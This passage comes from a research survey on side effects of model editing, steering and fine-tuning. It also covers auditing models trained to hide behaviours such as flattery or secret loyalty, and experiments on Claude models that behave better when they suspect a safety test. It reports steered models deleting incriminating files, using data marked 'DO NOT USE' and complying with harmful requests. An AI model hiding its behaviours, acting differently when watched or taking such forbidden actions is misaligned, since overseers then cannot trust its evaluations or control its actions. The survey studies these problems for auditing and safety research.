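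Pope and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5-nano. All three judges ranked the edits in the same order, from the large effects of distillation to the small ones of unlearning, but their counts agreed much less. For knowledge editing, the other judges accepted about half as many descriptions as Qwen did. For unlearning, they accepted one or two across all three collections of prompts, while Qwen accepted ten. In a blind test, a poor judge is more likely to miss a real difference than to invent one, so the lower counts don't refute Qwen's. Still, the side effects of unlearning are the least secure of the three sets of results.

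A description can also pass the test without being entirely true. GPT-5 tends to combine several differences in one description, and the judge may need only one of them to tell the models apart. If a description claims that a model has become both more clinical and more deceitful, it could pass because of the change in tone alone, even if the model is no more deceitful. A worrying claim in such a description therefore needs a separate test.

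The unlearned model is an imperfect control because it really had changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compares two sets of answers from the same unaltered model, so any apparent difference must be noise. It uses a fixed list of questions, but the same check would suit an open-ended search.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Pope and colleagues compare only the models' outputs. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) defines model diffing as comparing models' internal representations, though some researchers also use the term for comparing outputs. Comparing internal representations can reveal a change even when the models are processing text unrelated to it.

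Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, demonstrate this with 33 models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. Some had learned false facts about baking or other subjects, some gave bad advice, one loved cats, and some were hiding a secret word in a guessing game. The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens. At each position j, they averaged the difference:

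δ(j) = average of [h_tuned(j) − h_original(j)]

To find out what δ represents, they then inserted it into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". They also steered the fine-tuned model with δ. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling one's risk and buying high-growth stocks.

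To check that they weren't reading too much into these results, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained for. GPT-5 could also send five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general purpose of the training for 91 percent of the models, but for only 39 percent without the information from δ, even with 50 prompts.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by making cake-related text more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along δ with the corresponding part from the original model. All three models they tried became worse at predicting the training data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text, so the trace had been helping with the training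 data and, in those two models, hurting predictions of other text.

Mixing unrelated text into the training data greatly reduced the traces, even when that text made up only one-eleventh of the mix. With equal amounts of both, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the training. The dilution also made some models learn the false facts less well, which may partly explain the weaker traces. Broad training to turn a model into a chat assistant left few or no traces.

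### Searching for planted flaws

These results matter for testing auditing methods on models trained to have a known flaw, which researchers use because they know what a successful audit should find. If narrow training leaves an unusually obvious trace, a method may do well on these models but fail on one whose flaw emerged from broad, varied training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated data into the training set as possible without losing the intended flaw.

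A newer method, from *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), works better with mixed data. It subtracts the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's at many positions in ordinary text, lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position, and finds which tokens appear on the most lists. The method doesn't require access to activations, and it outperformed δ at every mixture tested, up to two parts unrelated text to one part training data.

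Kocher and colleagues also tried it on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with 52 planted beliefs about what other AI systems reward. Developers had trained the model to hide these beliefs, but the most frequent tokens pointed to at least a third of them. "Chocolate", for example, corresponded to a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. Such a token is a useful lead, but an auditor without the list of beliefs would find the match much harder to see, and would still have to discover what the model believed about chocolate.

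The way developers plant a flaw affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses, and an audit succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, 35.5 percent of audits succeeded. The best tool, which used another model to write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

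Most of the gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. For some of these, the success rate with the best tool was 87 percent. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples of the behaviour, and hardly at all with those that had also received the stronger training against confessing. An auditing tool's overall success rate therefore depends heavily on which models its developers chose to test.

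### What a search can miss

The choice of prompts limits what any of these methods can find. Pope and colleagues would have missed nearly all the effects of unlearning if they had used only Persona and TruthfulQA. Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to a belief about colour words in Spanish answers only when they used Spanish or multilingual text.

Kempf and colleagues had a similar experience with a model trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is a woman. They compared its answers with the original model's on 1,000 prompts from real conversations, using two automated methods that look for differences. Both methods detected a real side effect, which was that the fine-tuned model's answers were shorter and less detailed, but neither detected the assumption. A later check showed that the assumption never appeared in the answers, and few of the prompts could have brought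 it out.

Rare behaviours are hard to find even with suitable prompts. If an edited model does something dangerous in one answer out of a thousand, a sample of 20 answers has only a 2 percent chance of including it. Even a correct description of a rare behaviour may fail the blind test. Suppose a behaviour appears in 2 percent of the edited model's answers and never in the original's, and the judge always recognises it but rates all other answers at random. The AUC is then

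0.98 · 0.5 + 0.02 · 1 = 0.51

In the unlearning experiment, the weakest descriptions that passed had an AUC of about 0.57, even though the judge rated 400 answers for each. Pope and colleagues also kept answers to 112 tokens and did not test longer conversations, so they could not have found a change that appears only after several exchanges.

A model's settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied how much of it was harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers to questions about self-interest, oversight and harmful requests looked normal until more than three quarters of the training advice was harmful. Its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share rose when reasoning was off. Up to that three-quarters point, an audit in the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the problem, and the model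 would have become less safe if someone turned reasoning off to save money.

A report that finds no side effects should therefore state how large a change it could have missed, as Kaplan's does. For the blind test, Pope and colleagues give an approximate formula for the number of rated answers N needed to detect a given AUC:

N ≈ (z₁ + z₂)² / (3 · (AUC − 0.5)²)

Here z₁ depends on how strict the threshold is, and z₂ on how often the test should detect a real difference. With a threshold strict enough for 135 descriptions and an 80 percent chance of detection, an AUC of 0.62 requires about 410 answers per description. An AUC of 0.56 requires four times as many, because the gap from 0.5 is squared.

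## Why edits spill over and how they can be confined

A developer who finds a side effect can sometimes discard the edit, but preventing side effects in later edits requires some idea of the cause. Researchers have proposed four causes: the directions for different concepts overlap, edits are too strong, edits act where they aren't needed, and fine-tuning confines a model's activations to fewer directions. Several of these can contribute to side effects from the same edit, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

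### Overlapping directions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions. Language models appear to represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, so many of the directions must overlap. If u and v are two directions of length 1, pushing an activation by α along u also moves it along v by

α · (u · v) = α · cos(u, v)

With a cosine of 0.2, a push of 5 along one direction moves the activation by 1 along the other.

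Most overlaps are probably much smaller. Two random directions in a space of 4,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so the same push along one would move the activation by only about 0.08 along the other. But related concepts may overlap much more, and small shifts along very many directions could add up.

Edits to weights spill over in the same way. In a simplified form of ROME's update, changing the output for a key k by r also changes the output for another key k′ by r · (k · k′)/(k · k). If the two keys are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.2, the output for k′ changes by a fifth of the amount intended for k.

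Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this idea into a measure. If steering moves an activation from h to x, the damage is the average squared shift along all other feature directions f:

damage = average of (f · (x − h))² = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

Here Σ is the average of f fᵀ. Nobody can list all the features, so the researchers estimate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. In Qwen2.5-14B, accuracy on each of six benchmarks fell as the damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. These correlations are less conclusive than they seem, because the researchers varied the damage by changing the steering strength, and almost any measure of that strength would have tracked the loss of accuracy.

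Overlap is also a poor predictor of particular side effects, as the cross-effect matrices in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* showed. One possible reason is that a model's behaviour is more sensitive to some directions than to others. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* proposes measuring this sensitivity as curvature, which is how sharply the behaviour responds when the steering vector changes in a given direction. It then proposes removing the most sensitive components from the vector, which hardly alters the vector's direction or length. If the approach is right, a slight overlap with a sensitive direction can do more harm than a large overlap elsewhere.

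### Pushing too hard

Increasing the steering strength can eventually weaken the intended behaviour. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, the target trait became stronger as the steering strength rose, then weakened. The turning point depends on the model. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) steered seven instruction-tuned models towards using analogies. The Gemma 2 models' combined quality score peaked at a strength of 1 and collapsed beyond it, while Qwen2.5's was still rising at 2, the highest strength tested.

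Edits may spill over partly because adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation, as *a geometric account of activation steering through angle* points out. Suppose an activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and we add 5 along the first axis. The result, (8, 4), points more towards the first axis, as intended, but its length is about 8.9. Rotating the original activation to the same angle while keeping its length at 5 gives about (4.5, 2.2).

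Nguyen and colleagues compared these approaches on the task of weakening refusals. When plain addition reached a success rate of 30 to 40 percent on Gemma-2-9B, performance on other tasks dropped by 10 to 20 percent. Their method, COAST, keeps the length fixed and looks for the rotation that does the least damage as measured by Σ. It was up to 20 percent more accurate than addition at the same success rate, but it barely beat simple rotation, which also keeps the length fixed but ignores Σ. Averaged over steering strengths, its largest gain over simple rotation was on Llama-3.2-3B, where success rose from 52.7 to 54.8 percent and accuracy from 60.1 to 60.4. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping the length fixed.

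Excessive strength explains broken text better than it explains an unexpected change of opinion. Anthropic found side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet at strengths that left general knowledge intact. Lowering the strength also doesn't make an overlapping vector more precise. Halving the push from 5 to 2.5 reduces the side effect from 1 to 0.5, but it also halves the intended change.

### Edits that act where nobody needs them

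Most steering methods add the same vector to every token of every response. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a vector that makes a model mention pears, even when the user asks about something else. Likewise, a vector meant to reduce toxic language also acts on requests for recipes, where it can only do harm because there is no toxic language to correct.

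An edit can also activate for subjects it was not meant to change. *SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) gives the example of changing the developer of the browser Chrome from Google to Apple. The key for "Chrome" contains features specific to Chrome, but also general ones, such as being a proper noun, so an update tied to the whole key will also activate slightly for other names.

This cause explains side effects on unrelated inputs almost by definition, but it can't explain side effects on relevant ones. For example, steering a model to be warm with an upset customer might also make it less accurate, even though the developer wanted the vector to act in that conversation.

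### Does fine-tuning bunch activations together?

Raedler and colleagues suggest that steering was less precise in their fine-tuned models because fine-tuning increases anisotropy, which means that activations vary much more in some directions than in others. If activations are concentrated in fewer directions, the representations of unrelated behaviours overlap more, so steering one behaviour disturbs the others more.

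This is a hypothesis, and no direct test of it seems to exist. Such a test would have to measure both a model's anisotropy and the precision of steering at each stage of fine-tuning.

The indirect evidence is slightly against it. This evidence comes from studies of intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of coordinates needed to describe how activations vary. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2024), intrinsic dimension grew while Llama-2-7B learned to follow instructions. *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it sometimes fell early in fine-tuning but then generally rose. But in *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024), intrinsic dimension in the late layers was lower in the set-ups where activations grouped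 best by answer.

Intrinsic dimension differs from anisotropy. Points along a coiled spring need only one coordinate, the distance along the wire, but they spread out in three directions. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) examined more directly how variation spreads across directions in 18 models. The directions that determine the next token form a narrow region, and instruction tuning organised that region more sharply without widening it. This is compatible with some bunching near the output, but the experiments did not involve steering vectors for particular behaviours.

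Fine-tuning could also reduce precision without any bunching. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), activations before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.96, but the similarity of the sparse autoencoder features computed from them fell as low as 0.557. The autoencoder came from the pretrained model, so the drop may only mean that it fits the tuned model badly. If the shift is real, nearly unchanged activations can carry quite different features, and a steering direction found before fine-tuning may no longer have the same effect.

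A simpler explanation is that instruction tuning makes models resistant to steering, as *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports. If the intended effect shrinks and the side effects don't, the side effects will dominate, which is what Raedler and colleagues observed. But steering doesn't always lose precision after fine-tuning. In the seven instruction-tuned models of *From Geometry to Behavior*, the analogy vector improved analogies most, while fluency and instruction-following stayed stable or rose slightly.

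### A penalty on disturbing other facts

For edits to weights, the standard remedy is to penalise any change in the output for other facts. Let the columns of K₁ be the keys of the facts to edit and those of V₁ their new values, and let K₀ hold the keys of facts to preserve. The update Δ to the weight matrix W should minimise

‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖² + λ ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term is the error on the new facts. The second is the change in the output for the preserved ones, and λ sets its weight. Liu, Xu and colleagues point out that many editing methods are variants of this problem, which has an exact solution:

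Δ = R K₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + λ K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − W K₁

Suppose W has a single row, so that each fact's value is one number. We want to raise the value for the key (1, 0) by 1 and preserve the value for the key (0.2, 0.98), whose cosine with the first key is again 0.2. Without the penalty, the smallest update that works is Δ = (1, 0), which raises the preserved value by 0.2. With the penalty, the formula gives Δ = (1, −0.204). The edited value still rises by 1, and the preserved value doesn't change.

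If a second fact, with the key (0.2, −0.98), must also be preserved, the two preserved keys span the whole plane, so every possible edit disturbs at least one of the two facts. With λ = 12.5, the formula gives Δ = (0.5, 0). This edit achieves half the intended change and raises both preserved values by 0.1.

Real models are like the second case. Editors usually estimate K₀ from about 100,000 facts drawn from Wikipedia, far more than the number of dimensions in a key. A larger λ then improves specificity but weakens the edit.

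### Null-space editing

AlphaEdit was an attempt to escape this trade-off. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, restrict the update to directions that the preserved keys don't use, which mathematicians call the null space. They build a projection matrix P with P K₀ = 0 and replace Δ with ΔP, so that

(W + ΔP)K₀ = W K₀

The output for the preserved facts can't change, however large the update. The preservation term is therefore unnecessary, and the method minimises

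‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔP K_p‖²

where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The middle term keeps the update small. The solution for the complete update is

ΔP = R K₁ᵀ P (K_p K_pᵀ P + K₁K₁ᵀ P + I)⁻¹

In the example with one preserved key, P leaves only the direction (0.98, −0.2), which still allows a full edit. With two preserved keys, P is zero, so no edit is possible.

After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit's success rate on CounterFact was 98.9 percent, compared with 65.7 percent for MEMIT. Its specificity was also well above MEMIT's, at 67.9 percent compared with 51.6 percent. But this was still more than 21 points below the unedited model's 89.5 percent, even though AlphaEdit has a proof that it preserves other knowledge.

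*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) explains part of the gap. The keys in K₀ typically use every direction at least slightly, so the true null space contains only zero. AlphaEdit treats directions that the keys use very little as unused, so each edit leaks a small amount. The leakage grew over 2,000 edits, often exceeding MEMIT's. BetaEdit restores the penalty inside the approximate null space and adds earlier edits to the facts it protects. Liu, Liu and Li report that it still works after 10,000 edits, when most other methods have ruined the model.

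The proof also covers only the sampled facts. A neighbouring fact outside the sample gets no guarantee.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) confirmed AlphaEdit's main scores and then tested further edits. Each cell gives the success rate followed by specificity on CounterFact, both in percent.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
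| Llama 3.2, 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

Both scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so values near 50 percent are no better than chance. GPT-J's recovery is odd, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is real or an artefact of the evaluation. AlphaEdit also failed on Gemma 2 and Phi-3, with success rates below 50 percent after 2,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that the models' architecture is the cause. Gemma 2, for example, rescales the output of each feed-forward block, while AlphaEdit assumes that an update reaches the residual stream unchanged.

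SUIT, a method from Park and colleagues, confines the key and the new value instead of the update. To remove the general part of a key, SUIT collects the keys of 10,000 names, finds the strongest directions they share, and subtracts the key's components along those directions. For the value, it finds one direction that favours the new answer and one that favours the old, then swaps the activation's components along them. If the activation had 4 along the "Google" direction and 1 along the "Apple" direction, it now has 1 and 4. Park and colleagues report much higher specificity than AlphaEdit on three models, with no loss of editing success. This supports their view that general features in the key were causing some of the damage.

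### Shaping a steering vector

Developers can apply the same projection to steering. If t is the steering vector and c is a direction to protect, the adjusted vector is

t′ = t − ((t · c)/(c · c)) · c

If t = (1, 0) and c = (0.2, 0.98), subtracting t's component along c gives t′ = (0.96, −0.20), which is perpendicular to c. Partial orthogonalization uses this step to reduce needless refusals, such as declining to explain how to make a prop knife for a play. It uses t to represent needless refusal and c to represent justified refusal, then removes the component along t′ from the model's activations.

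Goyal and Daumé found that this and four other methods reduced needless refusals while largely preserving refusals of harmful requests. However, the method guarantees only that the two vectors are perpendicular at one layer, and they can still interact at the next. In the forecasting study, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusals.

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy therefore choose steering vectors by their measured effects. They use a sparse autoencoder to record how a vector changes the model's features, then look for a vector that raises the target feature and disturbs the others as little as possible. Suppose, with invented figures, that one vector raises the target by 1.0 and an unwanted feature by 0.6, while a second raises them by 0.1 and 0.5. If effects add up, the first vector minus 1.2 times the second raises the target by 0.88 and leaves the unwanted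 feature unchanged. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy report that their method balances steering and coherent text better than using average differences or the autoencoder's own feature directions.

In SteerScope, Yang and colleagues give a related reason why directions computed from activations have poor trade-offs: nothing in the computation limits how the model's behaviour will change. A measured vector has such limits, but only for features in the autoencoder's dictionary.

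### Steering only where it is needed

Conditional steering leaves the vector as it is and restricts when it acts. The method of Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, DSAS, attaches a gate g between 0 and 1 to each steered layer. For a token with activation h, the new activation is

h′ = (1 − g) · h + g · steered(h)

The gate is a simple classifier that developers train to tell examples of the unwanted behaviour, such as toxic text, from neutral examples. Its output, g, is the estimated probability that a token belongs to the unwanted group. If g is 0.05 on a harmless token, a push of 5 shrinks to 0.25, and the shift along a direction with a cosine of 0.2 to the push shrinks from 1 to 0.05.

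The earlier method CAST turns steering on or off by comparing activations with a threshold. MERA, also earlier, scales the steering strength by the distance from a classifier's boundary, which works only for one family of steering methods. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that DSAS reduced toxicity more than either method while preserving more of the model's performance. They also trained a gate and a steering function together. Without constraints, the gate stayed close to 1 for all inputs, so they added a penalty for changing activations on the control set.

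A gate can still make mistakes, and it doesn't reduce side effects on the inputs that need steering. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) addresses some of these side effects by adjusting the steering strength at each step of a response, based on whether the steered output is still plausible.

Another approach is to train the model in advance to tolerate the steering vector. In *Steering Without Side Effects* (2024), Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues first train a model so that adding the vector barely changes its outputs on harmless prompts, as measured by KL divergence, and then steer it. Their steered Llama 2 resisted more jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and remained almost as helpful on ordinary requests. Like a gate, this approach depends on the harmless prompts used in training resembling those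 the model later receives.

### Keeping fine-tuning narrow

A KL penalty adds the divergence from the original model to the training objective:

loss = error on the training examples + β · KL(original‖fine-tuned)

The penalty's effect depends on which prompts are used to compute the divergence. In the toy model of bad medical advice, a penalty on non-medical prompts affects only the general harmfulness g, so training can reach the narrow solution, in which the medical part m is 2 and g is 0. A penalty on medical prompts opposes g + m, the sum that training pushes toward 2. If we treat the training loss and the penalty as squared errors of equal weight, g + m settles at 1, and half of that may still be general harmfulness.

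This matches the drawback Kaczér and colleagues found when they penalised divergence on the training examples. The benefit may not last either, because when Soligo, Turner and colleagues removed the penalty and trained their narrow model further, it did not stay narrow.

Developers can instead block the unwanted change at its source. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues first identify directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts. During training, they remove the component along each such direction d, of length 1:

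h′ = h − (h · d) · d

The researchers remove these directions during training, so the model has to learn to improve its answers without using them. In the toy model, this amounts to holding g at zero. After training, the researchers stop removing the directions. The method cut misaligned answers about tenfold without worsening performance on the training task. It works only if someone can recognise the unwanted concept in the activations beforehand.

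In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. This requires no access to activations. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training answers that are all in Spanish and in capital letters. If the training prompts say that the model always speaksSpanish, the model learns to use capitals but still answers in English once the instruction is removed. Because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, training does little to make it a general habit.

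The educational version of the insecure-code data works on a similar principle, but mentioning a class was enough to bring out misaligned answers in GPT-4.1. An inoculated behaviour may likewise return when a user writes something like the training instruction.

### Side effects that nobody listed

All these remedies require someone to specify what to protect, whether as a sample of facts, a direction or a set of prompts. An edit can spill over into anything left out. The clearest evidence comes from Goyal and Daumé, who found that jailbreaks succeeded substantially more often after steering, even with versions of the methods that explicitly protected justified refusals.

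Designers may also tune a method to the score used to evaluate it. In Liu, Xu and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3, someone choosing λ by the older ZsRE specificity score would have picked 15,000, but at that value the edits changed the model's most probable first token on more than half of the unrelated questions. AlphaEdit raises a similar worry. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced its probability-based scores, but the edited models wrote incoherent text. They could not determine whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

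A broad sample may also protect abilities it doesn't cover, because different abilities rely on some of the same directions. AlphaEdit's sample contains only facts, yet the edited models' scores on six general language tasks held up through 3,000 edits, well beyond the point where scores had collapsed under older methods. But Llama 3 8B's ability to tell which requests to refuse dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits, and by 10,000 its MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to 0.1.

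A more practical reply is to keep the behaviours used to design an edit separate from those used to judge it, as developers already do with training and test data. The tests should cover changed conditions as well as new topics. For a vector that reduces needless refusals, that means testing it against jailbreaks not used to build it.

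## Why precise edits matter for alignment work

Alignment researchers edit models to explain their behaviour, test their safety, audit their decisions and correct their faults. People can mistake a side effect of an experimental edit for the experiment's result, and the side effects of a correction reach users.

### Controlling honesty without finding it

Suppose researchers find a vector that makes a model more truthful when they add it to the activations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this experiment shows only a "control handle", a means of changing how the model behaves. In their view, it does not show that the model represents honesty or has an honesty variable.

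The argument relies on Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung is association, such as whether a probe can detect from the activations that a statement is a lie. The next is intervention, such as whether changing the activations changes how often the model lies. The highest is the counterfactual, such as whether the model would have told the truth instead of this particular lie if its activations had been different. Evidence from one rung isn't enough to answer a question on a higher one.

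Steering is an intervention. It establishes that

p(y | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α

where y is the output and "do" means that the researcher set the activation instead of just observing it. To call v an honesty variable is to claim that the model itself uses v to compute honest or dishonest answers. Joshi and colleagues give three reasons why it might not. The vector may mix several concepts, other vectors may work equally well, and the effect may come from a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

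An invented example shows how a mixture could mislead. Suppose a model makes 100 statements, of which 60 are true. With the vector added, it declines to make 50 of them, and 40 of the remaining 50 are true. The share of its statements that are true has risen from 60 to 80 percent, but the vector may simply have made the model more cautious. Counting the 50 missing statements would show that 20 of them were true.

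Joshi and colleagues ask for three further kinds of evidence. The vector's effect should carry over to new kinds of text and be specific to a small part of the activation space. Ideally, the vector should also combine with the model's other computations as an honesty variable would. For example, if a knowledge edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, steering it towards honesty should make it say "Rome", because that is now what it believes. A vector that made it say "Paris" would be acting on accuracy rather than honesty.

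The problem seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They inferred a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of mistaken beliefs.

### Steering against test awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic faced this problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. One of its tests put the model in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something wrong and apparently get away with it. The model never misbehaved, but in more than 80 percent of its answers it said that the scenario might be a test.

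Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a test of whether this awareness explained the good behaviour. The researchers collected 14 vectors that seemed related to it. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". The other four were differences between activations on pairs of prompts, such as one calling a scenario fictional and one calling it real. The researchers steered against one vector at a time, at every token, and counted misaligned actions. As a control, they did the same with ten random features, scaled to the same length as the chosen features.

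Every chosen vector made the model mention tests less often, and some made it misbehave. The random features reduced these mentions less and caused no misaligned actions.

| Test | Unsteered: mentions being tested | Unsteered: misaligned | Steered: misaligned | Claude Sonnet 4, unsteered: misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented scenarios (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the vector | about 11% |
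| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

The 8 or 9 percent figure is the highest result from 14 vectors, at a strength the researchers had tuned for a large effect, so it is not a reliable estimate of the model's true rate of misbehaviour. Most of the other vectors gave between 0 and 5 percent. Zero cases in 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent, so a vector with one or two cases adds little evidence.

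### Damage, ethics or awareness?

The results with random features make it unlikely that just any vector of the same length would have caused the misaligned actions, but they don't entirely rule out general damage. Vectors of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts, and the smaller drop in mentions of testing suggests that the random features may have disturbed it less. The four vectors from pairs of prompts were not scaled to the same length, so the control doesn't match them in length. A better control would use random vectors that reduce general ability as much as the tested vectors do, or that cause the same KL divergence on ordinary prompts.

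The researchers discarded garbled responses, but a model can write fluently and still reason badly. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without any visible reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering. Anthropic suggests that the steering may have put the model into a mode of taking every available action, or may have degraded its reasoning. Degraded reasoning fits another transcript less well. In that one, the steered model trained a system on user data marked "DO NOT USE", but it evidently still understood the rule, because it wrote that using the data violated the policy.

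The vectors might also contain something other than test awareness. Suppose v is the average of a pure awareness direction a and a pure ethics direction e, so v = (a + e)/2. Subtracting 4v then removes 2a and 2e, which makes the model less ethical as well as less suspicious. Anthropic considers this unlikely because neither the prompt pairs nor the features' labels refer to good or bad behaviour. This is weak evidence, because the company's earlier work on Claude 3 Sonnet found that a feature's label may not match the effect of steering it.

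The feature "Fake or suspicious content" illustrates the difficulty. Steering against it had some of the strongest effects in a second experiment, in which another model acted out longer scenarios with Claude. A feature for suspicion could help a model recognise fraud as well as tests. The increase in misbehaviour was mostly compliance with harmful instructions, and a less suspicious model would comply more whether or not it thought it was in a test. Researchers could check by giving the steered model harmful requests that look nothing like a test. If it also complied with those more often than the unsteered model, the vector would be affecting more than test awareness.

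The result is still informative, because the strongest effects in the second experiment were well outside the range for random features, and an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final one under the same steering. Anthropic concludes that the model's good behaviour depends partly on test awareness but also improved independently of it during training. The claim about test awareness requires the vectors to be fairly specific. The claim about training is safer, because vectors that damaged the model or mixed in other concepts would more likely have exaggerated the final model's misbehaviour than hidden it.

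### Later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Opus 4.5 and, in February 2026, with Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the later findings. Steering against test awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from whoever set it up, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic suggested that either the model would be more open to misuse in real settings, or considering whether a request is a test is part of how it recognises misuse. If the second explanation is right, steering removes an ability that the model would also use outside tests, so the increase would be a side effect of steering and would not predict how the model behaves in real settings.

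According to thezvi, the steering made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested but often had little effect on its unspoken awareness of being tested. An experimenter who checks only the model's words could therefore wrongly conclude that the awareness is gone.

Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic also studied suppressing test awareness in the later Claude Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that test awareness in Claude Sonnet 5 had produced "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

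More recent work relies more on reading activations than on changing them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator model that used a tool to translate activations into English. The investigator found signs that an early version of the model was aware of being tested but didn't say so, including in cases where it behaved well and cases where it complied with a harmful request anyway. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, this evidence is from the lowest rung, because it can show that awareness is present but not what the model would have done without it.

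The same gap remains for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. A judge concluded that test awareness, spoken or unspoken, had shaped a concrete choice in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

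### When the model notices the steering

Models can sometimes detect steering. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a thought into their activations and asked whether they detected one. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time. It rarely reported a concept without an injection.

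Experiments on test awareness are harder to interpret if a model can notice that its activations are being steered. Real users don't steer Claude's activations, so noticing the interference gives the model a new reason to think it is in a test. Steering could then remove one sign of testing and add another, and the experiment would underestimate how badly the model behaves when it suspects nothing. Using random vectors as a control wouldn't fully correct for this, because a model may notice a meaningful concept more easily than a random vector.

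The effect on the Sonnet 4.5 results was probably small. Lindsey asked the models directly, told them what to look for and still got a positive answer only about one time in five. A safety test doesn't ask about interference or tell the model what to look for. But models have improved since, and interference can affect a model's answers even if the model doesn't mention it.

### Auditing decisions by steering gender and race

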